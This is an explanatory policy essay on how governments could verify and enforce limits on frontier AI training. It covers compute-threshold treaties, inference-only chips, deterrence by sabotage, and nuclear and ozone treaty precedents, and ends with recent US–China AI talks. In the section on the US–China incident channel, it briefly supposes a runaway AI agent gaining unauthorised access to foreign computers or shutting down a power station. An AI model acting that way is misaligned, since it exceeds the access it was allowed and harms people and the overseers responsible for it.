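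Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: watching the chips that inspectors know about, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They compared eight proposed agreements and found that most of the attention went to the first job. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because dangerous systems may come to need less computing and so fit into smaller buildings.

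### How would an agreement work, from rule to penalty?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty that covers every step. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states and be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would coordinate inspections.

The draft limits training by the amount of computing, which it counts in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

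| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports it first; inspectors approve and monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the prohibited amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^25 FLOP, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* notes that models above it face only additional requirements. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Even if those chips were no faster than Nvidia's older H100, the training would have used about a thousand times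 the draft's limit.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can tell before a training run what the model will be able to do. They also wanted a margin in case algorithms improve. They call their figures guesses that need more study.

The next step is to count the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register their location, type and number, and they would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

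A cloud company in Poland with 3,000 H100s, for example, could keep its chips and go on running existing models for customers. To train a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, it would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute required. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. The company could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

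The company might also cheat. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited amount of training, but 3,000 could do it in about four days, so annual visits would be too infrequent. Inspectors would need continuous access, along with cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of the company's declared work and compare the results.

If inspectors caught the company, the Polish government would have to stop the run and report it. If the government refused, other members could turn to diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. The draft has a dispute process meant to prevent escalation, but members could eventually disrupt the project themselves. Gathering the chips in declared buildings would make them easier to disable.

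States outside the coalition would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment from its members. The coalition would offer them security and access to permitted AI if they joined, and might impose sanctions if they didn't. It could also disrupt a superintelligence project in a state that never signed. The draft justifies these measures on the grounds that a single superintelligence built by an outsider would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

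Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer of them. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or violations harder to detect. Research on how to train large models on chips scattered across many towns would presumably be restricted because it would make violations harder to detect. Work on narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, could continue. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so governments could check for it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

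Inspectors could also review the code of declared training runs for new methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that this works only on monitored chips, so it can't reveal what happens in a secret data centre. Some models may also be able to do the forbidden research themselves. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to watch nearly every cluster to be confident that nobody was using one for this. Scher and colleagues concede that controls on training alone won't be enough if, before the treaty starts, somebody trains a system that can largely automate AI research. That risk is harder to accept now than it was in 2025.

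The authors think the agreement would be technically sufficient if it started immediately, but they also see no political will for it and find it hard to predict how well enforcement would work. They accept that it would end the United States' lead, expose sensitive information and hurt industry. It might also fail if somebody found a different way to build AI that needed far less computing.

### Could governments build a pause into the chips?

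In early October 2026, Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, with more than two dozen other researchers, published a working paper on pausing the training of new frontier models for about ten years. Their plan would take away most of the hardware that makes cheating possible. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run finished models to answer questions or do tasks.

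Inference runs in one direction, from question to answer. Training also works backwards from each error to calculate how to change every parameter, then changes them. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations training needs and specialise in the others. The chip could also block any model that had not passed safety standards.

One version wires a single model's parameters permanently into the chip. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes such a design and evaluates it from a detailed chip layout. A customer who wanted a different model would need new chips, which is a serious drawback while developers release better models every few months. But Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in the Mint op-ed *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*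 that a pause would make such chips more attractive. Hardwiring would also make mistakes last longer, since a developer couldn't retrain the model to remove a flaw.

More flexible chips would be harder to secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considered blocking the backward step of training on general AI hardware. It rated feasibility as low, gave a timeline of 2 to 15 years, and warned that it might be impossible because the step is mathematically similar to other operations. In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still listed secure inference-only chips as an open research question.

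If permitted chips were merely bad at training, users could still use them to help train a model. In one common training method, a model attempts a task many times and then learns from its successes. The attempts are inference, so someone could run them on permitted chips and use a small hidden cluster only to update the parameters. This wouldn't work if the model were wired into the permitted chips, because they would keep running the old version after every update.

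Under the plan, governments would register the millions of existing chips and check that nobody was using them for training. The old chips would go out of service as the new ones became available. Some might go to internationally run "scientific preserves", where researchers could use them openly on declared projects. Until the old chips were gone, the plan would need much the same inspections as the treaty.

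Fithian thinks the register is feasible because expensive equipment leaves records when somebody makes it, sells it or writes it off against tax. He also thinks a cheat would have to operate on a huge scale for months while pretending to do something else. But he told Nautilus that the tools for checking what chips are doing are still in development. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that these tools would have to account for more than 95% of a chip's computing, wipe its memory every few minutes, or check its output strictly enough to leave almost no room for smuggled data. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

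The plan is based on the assumption that the United States and China both want to pause but don't trust each other. It offers a way to keep a bargain that both governments want, but a government that preferred to race would refuse to sign.

### Could states deter each other without a treaty?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way to restrain a state that refuses limits on AI. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the project was close to giving the rival dominance. If every great power could do this, none could count on a bid for dominance succeeding. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think the great powers are already in this position.

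Spies might begin by sabotaging a rival's training run. If that failed, a state could launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments tell each other in advance what would provoke each step, and that they build data centres away from cities so that fewer people would die in a strike. It would still restrict chips, mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states.

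The threat works only if states can tell when a rival has gone too far. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised this objection in a 2025 essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous system may look just like one training a better chatbot, and a breakthrough in software may not change the building. A state could miss the real danger or bomb a harmless project. Spies could help, given the AI companies' weak security, but tightening security to protect the models from theft would also make the projects harder for rivals to see.

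The risk of escalation is harder to answer. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM requires a country to strike first, on a nuclear power's territory, because of a forecast about software. A rival that doubts anyone would take this risk has no reason to stop, while one that believes the threat may hide its project, move it underground or disable the other side's weapons first. Sabotage would also only delay the project, since the engineers would keep their knowledge and could rebuild.

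MAIM has an advantage over the other two plans because it doesn't depend on the consent of the state it restrains. It could also support a treaty by deterring governments from breaking it. On its own, however, MAIM would let both sides race until they came near a limit they had never agreed on.

### How quickly does the computing requirement fall?

All three plans get harder to enforce as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely:

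- In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7 times a year.
- Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate for language models by Anson Ho and colleagues of about three times a year. Its uncertainty range runs from just under two to just over five.
- Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about four times a year.
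- A 2025 study led by Hans Gundlach of MIT could find less than a 100-fold gain for small models between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5 times a year. It concluded that most of the larger gains appeared only when developers trained at large scale.

Small differences in the rate add up. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 33 years to do the computing that 100,000 chips of the same kind do in four months. If efficiency kept improving, a later project could match the same model much sooner:

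| Efficiency gain per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 4 years | 7 months |
| 1.7 times | 2 years | 2 months |
| 3 times | 7 weeks | 5 hours |
| 4 times | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The figures at the bottom of the last column are unreliable because researchers made these gains while their computing for experiments grew every year, and an agreement would take much of that computing away. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a small hidden project would also gain less than these averages. But if efficiency tripled every year, the ten-year pause would become very hard to enforce well before it ended. Its supporters accept that its length depends on efficiency, which is why they say only that it "could" last a decade or more.

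The treaty would restrict research and lower the limits to counter more efficient algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years to keep the same protection. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. Progress could also come in jumps. The researchers cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress at once.

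MAIM would also work less well. Two governments might watch a handful of giant data centres and threaten to destroy them, but they couldn't make the same threat against thousands of ordinary buildings.

Limits on training also don't cover the gains that come from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Stronger inference-only chips would make the extra computation cheaper, so the restricted-chip pause would depend on somebody deciding which models were safe to run, and for how long.

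### Could a secret project stay hidden?

The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips. But it relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies should do considerably better.

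Governments would have to find nearly all the chips. If they found 99%, about 200,000 would still be missing, more than enough to train another GPT-6 Astra. A cheat would need somewhere to put them, and satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues agree that sites of this size are probably easy to find. They aren't sure about sites with 1,000 chips, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, even though the legal limit they propose is 16.

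So the treaty would prohibit clusters that its inspectors might never find. A thousand hidden H100s could break the training limit in 12 days, but with today's methods they would take decades to train a frontier model. Most of the treaty's protection comes from this gap between breaking the limit and building something dangerous, and better algorithms would narrow it.

Most estimates of what inspectors could find describe the size of project they could detect, but a government deciding whether to sign would also want to know the probability of detection. The longer a project ran, the more likely inspectors would be to catch it. To use invented numbers, if inspectors had a 10% chance of discovering a secret project in any given month, they would catch a six-month project 47% of the time and a two-month project 19% of the time. With a 30% chance each month, they would catch the longer project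 88% of the time and the shorter one 51% of the time. Greater efficiency would therefore help a cheat by making the project quicker as well as smaller.

A study published in November 2026 gives some evidence of what goes unnoticed. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that the nonprofit Unemployment Labs examined the published parameters of Chinese models for traces of the random numbers that training starts from, whose pattern depends on the type of chip. The nonprofit identified six models from four Chinese companies that appeared to have trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American law bars companies from exporting to China. It estimated that two of the models had each needed thousands of these chips for two to three months. The method was also right for all 24 models it was tested on whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

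This doesn't prove smuggling, since Chinese companies could rent such chips abroad. The companies also weren't hiding from a worldwide inspection system. But outsiders established what hardware they had used only after the training was over, and only because the companies had published the results, which a secret project wouldn't do.

### Who would stop a great power?

A country like Poland could hardly resist pressure from the United States and China together. Either of those two would face much weaker pressure if it broke the agreement. In the draft treaty, the Executive Council approves surprise inspections and makes active decisions by consensus, which appears to let either country block an inspection of itself. The proposal by Scher and colleagues therefore relies heavily on the two governments' intelligence services. If one side caught the other cheating, its main response would be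 to leave the agreement and start racing again.

Mint describes the pause as a repeated game, in which a country that cheats today gives up the benefits of cooperation later. That loss could be enough to deter cheating. The argument is strong as long as the cheating country can't win before the other side finds out.

The temptation to cheat may grow with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China in which both keep adding chips. As the chips accumulate, each country could build the next system faster by cheating, even if both have complied so far and neither has gotten further ahead. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring lets cooperation last until month 31.8, and doubling it rules cooperation out from the start. The paper applies this to a plan by the AI Futures Project for the two countries to pause for five years from 2035, so month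 31.8 would be just over halfway through.

The restricted-chip pause deals with this better than the treaty does. It would stop the supply of new training chips and gradually remove the old ones, so the temptation from growing hardware would shrink. The treaty would let existing chips stay, and a government that expelled the inspectors could use them immediately. With a million chips, it could in principle repeat GPT-6 Astra's training in about two weeks, long before most sanctions would hurt.

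*AI Breakout Time* suggests designing the limits around this interval. The nuclear deal with Iran similarly restricted the country's equipment so that a rush to build a bomb would take long enough for others to react. A higher limit on AI would let companies do more but leave less warning of a breach. Scher and colleagues say that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because it would also take away the AI that people already use.

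Removing training chips would also slow AI progress after the pause ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) warns that computing left unused during a pause could speed up progress afterwards. In its main scenario, a 12-month pause still lowers the total risk if it begins early, but raises it if it begins after about month 13.

Outsiders also lose power over China as it builds more of its own supply chain. Fithian says China still depends on imported components and is not close to making everything itself. But The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that experts expect the latest American restrictions to strengthen Beijing's incentive to develop its own chips, and Alibaba says it is training its next models on in-house chips. If China succeeds, a coalition could no longer stop it by withholding machines, and enforcing limits would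 depend on either MAIM or China's consent.

### How could governments abuse these powers?

Under the draft treaty, the technical body would share details of declared training runs with the United States and China, giving the inspection system's two leaders a great deal of information about everyone else. A French hospital that wanted to train a large model on patient records might need American and Chinese approval, unless the body granted medicine an exemption. The two countries could refuse for safety reasons or to protect their own companies, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

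A government that watches researchers by listing people with forbidden skills, questioning them and monitoring their jobs could use the same list against dissidents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and propose narrow legal powers, shared control and openness about what inspectors do. They argue that a race would be worse, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. That argument is persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is close, but less so to someone who expects it in 2100 and would have to accept decades of surveillance to prevent a danger that might not have come in their lifetime.

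The restricted-chip pause would need less surveillance once the old chips were gone, but it would give power to whoever approved the models. Mint warns that, without regulation, existing developers could become privileged monopolists, since nobody could train a competitor. Off-switches would concentrate power further. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a circuit that would check each new licence against a public key built into the chip. The holder of the matching private key could withhold licences from a country's chips, either for a breach of the treaty or in an unrelated trade dispute.

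MAIM needs no inspectors, but it gives governments an excuse to spy on each other's companies and attack them. A state could call any profitable data centre a threat to its survival, and no court or technical body would have to agree.

### What could governments enforce today?

The oldest methods are the readiest. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for new chips, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies now. They would have broad access to the buildings and could read internal messages and work logs. Other measures would take longer:

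| Measure | When it could work |
| --- | --- |
| Registering most chips, finding data centres above about 10,000 H100s, placing inspectors in known sites | Now |
| Tracking all new AI chips from the factory | Now, with the cooperation of the few countries that make them |
| Checking from a distance what chips are doing, against a determined state | About 2 to 5 years of development, then 1 to 2 more to refit chips already under tracking |
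| New chips that can link at high speed only to a small fixed group | 3 to 5 years |
| Blocking the backward step of training on general AI chips | 2 to 15 years, if it is possible |
| Reliably finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips | No known method |

The dates for remote checks come from Scher and colleagues, who drew on a 2024 study and had seen little progress since. The dates for restricted links and blocked operations come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, whose projections start from 2025.

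Governments could therefore enforce a crude limit on large, known sites fairly soon, but companies would have to let foreign inspectors see some of their most valuable secrets. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort for cases where companies refuse or a government doesn't trust the checks. States could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm, with today's equipment, that the chips had no power. Every service that ran on those chips would shut down, so each government would agree only if it feared its rival's AI more than it valued its own.

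## Have states coordinated over dangerous technology before, and are they doing so over AI?

Every plan for enforcing limits on AI, except one that relies on threats alone, needs governments to agree to it and then keep their word. Governments have signed more than 250,000 international treaties. These provide a long record for judging the plans, but researchers have measured the effects of only a small fraction of them.

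### Do treaties usually work?

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues spent ten years on *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), which combined all the quantitative studies of treaty effects they could find. According to the lead author's summary for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and found 224 studies among 24,096 records. The combined estimates use the 82 better ones.

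The studies measured different things, such as rates of child labour and ease of migration, so the team converted the results to Z-statistics to compare them. A Z-statistic is normally an estimated effect divided by its standard error. It measures how clearly the effect stands out from chance, but not how large it is. A small effect across a hundred countries can therefore have a higher Z-statistic than a large effect across ten.

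Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that child labour rose with membership of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and fell with membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. They suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face little penalty for breaking them.

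The team also compared four ways of getting members to keep their commitments: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement, which includes financial sanctions and expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. This weakens the case for relying on inspections alone to sustain an AI treaty, since inspections are a form of oversight.

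Adding sanctions to a weak treaty might not make it work, because governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The effects of security treaties are also hard to measure, since many of these treaties exist to prevent rare events such as wars. Finding no measurable effect therefore doesn't show that a treaty had no effect.

Treaties from smaller negotiating forums tended to do better, perhaps because negotiators at large conferences weaken a text until everybody can sign it. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore be stronger than a global one, but it would leave out the other developers who might build advanced AI. The studies also found larger effects when counting from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues think this means negotiating changes how governments behave, but some governments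 may instead have changed policy first and signed afterwards.

The study covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it has no evidence on the arms-control agreements between Washington and Moscow, which are probably the closest model for a deal between two AI powers.

### Why did the plan to give up the atomic bomb fail?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand control of the technology to an international body. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. They call it a rare moment when influential people in a state with a monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

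In 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about an arms race. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the control of atomic energy. The American government then asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, to work out a policy. Their consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the drafting.

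The Acheson–Lilienthal report, finished in March 1946, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and do all the dangerous atomic work itself. This would have made cheating easy to recognise, because any national enrichment plant would have been a breach, whatever its stated purpose. Inspectors would not have had to work out whether each batch of enriched uranium was meant for power stations or weapons. The report included little about punishment. According to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on transparency and cooperation.

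Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, thought this too weak. On 14 June he told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His plan kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

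A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed keeping the veto and reversing the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American, and then work out the controls.

Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the American offer to disarm later a "pinky promise". Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were building some. A leading AI power that offered to stop in exchange for inspections would face the same problem, because either it would give up its advantage before it could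 check on its rivals, or they would let inspectors in while it kept its advantage.

The veto mattered to Moscow because it expected to lose most votes in the United Nations of 1946. But abolishing the veto would not have helped enforcement much, because punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would probably have meant war with it. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that Baruch's language on punishment added nothing to the treaty and was almost certain to put the Russians off.

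The commission approved the American plan at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, received much weaker powers than the plan proposed and owns no mines.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. By mid-1946, about when Baruch gave his speech, the American administration had given up any hope it had for international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Stalin also had an alternative to signing,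 because his scientists had sped up their own bomb project after Hiroshima.

The episode does show that a radical plan can become official policy quickly. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the world's strongest country, had formally proposed putting its most powerful weapon under international ownership. Some people who normally thought in terms of national power supported the plan, though Zaidi and Dafoe found that their support was often tenuous or cynical. They also warn that this is a single case, that the historical work is much better on the American side than on the Soviet one, and that one large shock could have led to a different outcome. Still, the United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, and the Soviet Union, the state it most needed to persuade, spent those years building its own.

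### Which later treaties held?

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons but before the technology had reached most other countries. The treaty let those five keep their weapons, and they promised to negotiate disarmament. Other countries that joined promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

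IAEA inspectors check that promise, but the agency cannot punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that it reports to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The five countries allowed to keep nuclear weapons are also the five with vetoes on the Council. The treaty got round Baruch's problem by putting its strictest limits on countries that have no veto.

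Iran shows how the Non-Proliferation Treaty works when a member cheats. Iran began a secret weapons programme around the end of the 1990s, and in 2002 an exiled opposition group, rather than inspectors, exposed it. Inspectors then confirmed violations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, while IAEA reports still showed Iran complying, and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran then gradually stopped complying, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Enforcement depended on what a few powerful governments wanted at the time.

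Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Nine is far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the treaty, because American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan a reason to do without a bomb.

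The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. It too came after several states had developed the weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly went on developing biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States later rejected a proposed verification method because of concerns about companies' proprietary information. AI companies would also object to verification that put their proprietary information at risk.

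The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors who can visit any member state and who oversee the destruction of stockpiles. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and its penalty under the convention was losing some of its membership rights.

Wasil and colleagues conclude from these cases that verification is essential, whereas Hoffman and colleagues found no link between oversight or transparency and a treaty's success. Both could be right, because inspectors may be necessary for discovering a breach and still achieve little when nobody acts on their findings. The methods also differ, since Wasil and colleagues look closely at five chosen arrangements while Hoffman and colleagues average over many treaties.

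The United States and Russia have inspected each other's nuclear arsenals. Under START I, their nuclear arms treaty of the 1990s, each side could keep inspectors at certain of the other's facilities around the clock to check every vehicle big enough to hide a missile. A joint commission settled disputes by consensus. The successor treaty, New START, had similar rules but no permanent inspectors. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States could revoke Russian inspectors' visas in response, but it could not force Russia to readmit American inspectors.

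The most encouraging precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits gases that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones, CFCs, had been used in refrigerators for decades before the limits came. Members first agreed to cut production in steps, and later agreed to end it. They also restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed outside, and richer members paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and members have phased out about 99% of these gases.

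Scientists could detect violations of the Montreal Protocol by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, and later measurements pointed to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The protocol's trade restrictions also fit the finding that enforcement makes treaties more effective, although environmental treaties showed no effect on average.

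But the Montreal Protocol required much less of its members than a limit on AI would. A handful of chemical companies made most of the gases and had substitutes to sell, and no country expected the gases to give it a military advantage. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the protocol may only have formalized early cuts that countries were already willing to make.

### Where does the comparison with AI break down?

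Governments owned and paid for the early nuclear programmes, while private companies build most advanced AI. A government that signs an AI treaty therefore has to control companies that may have more money and expertise than its regulator, and that can lobby against ratification. Zaidi and Dafoe expected the private sector to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. Governments can restrain companies, as they did with the makers of CFCs, but having to do so adds a step at which the treaty can fail.

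Countries find it harder to agree to limit a technology that is commercially valuable. In the 1940s nobody knew whether atomic energy would make money, so countries had little to lose in the short run by giving up national control of it. AI is already in use in offices and hospitals around the world. CFC makers could sell their customers a different gas, but a company whose business is the most capable AI model would have no close substitute to offer if a treaty banned it.

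AI is also far easier to copy than a bomb, which makes disarmament harder to check. Under START, inspectors could count missiles and watch workers cut them up. An inspector who watched a company delete a model could never be sure that nobody had kept a copy. Proposed compute treaties concentrate on chips because they are the part of AI most like uranium, but chips have millions of legitimate users.

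Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back, extra warheads add little. This made it easier for Washington and Moscow to agree on a ceiling. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being worth having. If there is none, each side will always have something to gain by slightly exceeding an agreed limit.

People understood the danger of nuclear weapons after seeing the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The risk of an AI accident is more theoretical and can sound far-fetched. The incidents of 2026 have given governments something concrete to discuss, but an attack on a company's servers doesn't frighten people as much as the destruction of a city.

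Some differences favour cooperation on AI. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers have more in common than the United States and Stalin's Soviet Union did, that they know more about each other, and that their interests are less directly opposed. The point about information still seems right, but the point about interests is harder to accept after five more years of rivalry over chips.

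### What have the United States and China agreed?

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that the two governments then went more than two years without another official dialogue on AI.

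In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed that their governments should talk about AI, as China's State Council confirmed on its website. In early September, Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the two sides were preparing the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met for about eight hours in New York days before Xi's state visit to Washington and discussed how each country might notify the other of an AI incident.

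The White House published the results of the visit on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Neither government said what would count as an incident or how much each side would have to tell the other.

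The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both governments knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but an AI incident could be anything from a strange test result to a blackout. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Without that requirement, an official in Washington could learn about an American company's runaway agent from Beijing. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they pass it on, Triolo said.

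A working channel between the United States and China could stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which would be very useful if a runaway AI agent shut down a Chinese power station. But it would not limit either country's AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the two countries may not be able to agree on much more at present, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

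Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. At the summit, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called on the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism. The incident channel looked less settled than it had in September. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, with its scope and operation still unclear.

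A day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

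As Bessent described it, the understanding does not define what counts as human involvement or as a "major" action. A general who approves a list of 500 targets after ten seconds' thought is involved in the decision, and using a drone that picks its own targets might not count as "major". In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. The new understanding covers much more but is only spoken, and governments usually find it easier to deny or reinterpret a spoken promise than a published one.

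Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the race. The plan doesn't strictly contradict his Shenzhen speech, since he could oppose global rules and still accept a bilateral deal. But he didn't say what the guardrails would require, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December.

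The American and Chinese governments have moved from no official dialogue to regular contact in seven months, which is quick for diplomacy, but neither has accepted a limit on what it may build. During the same week in November, they clashed over the new American chip rule. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

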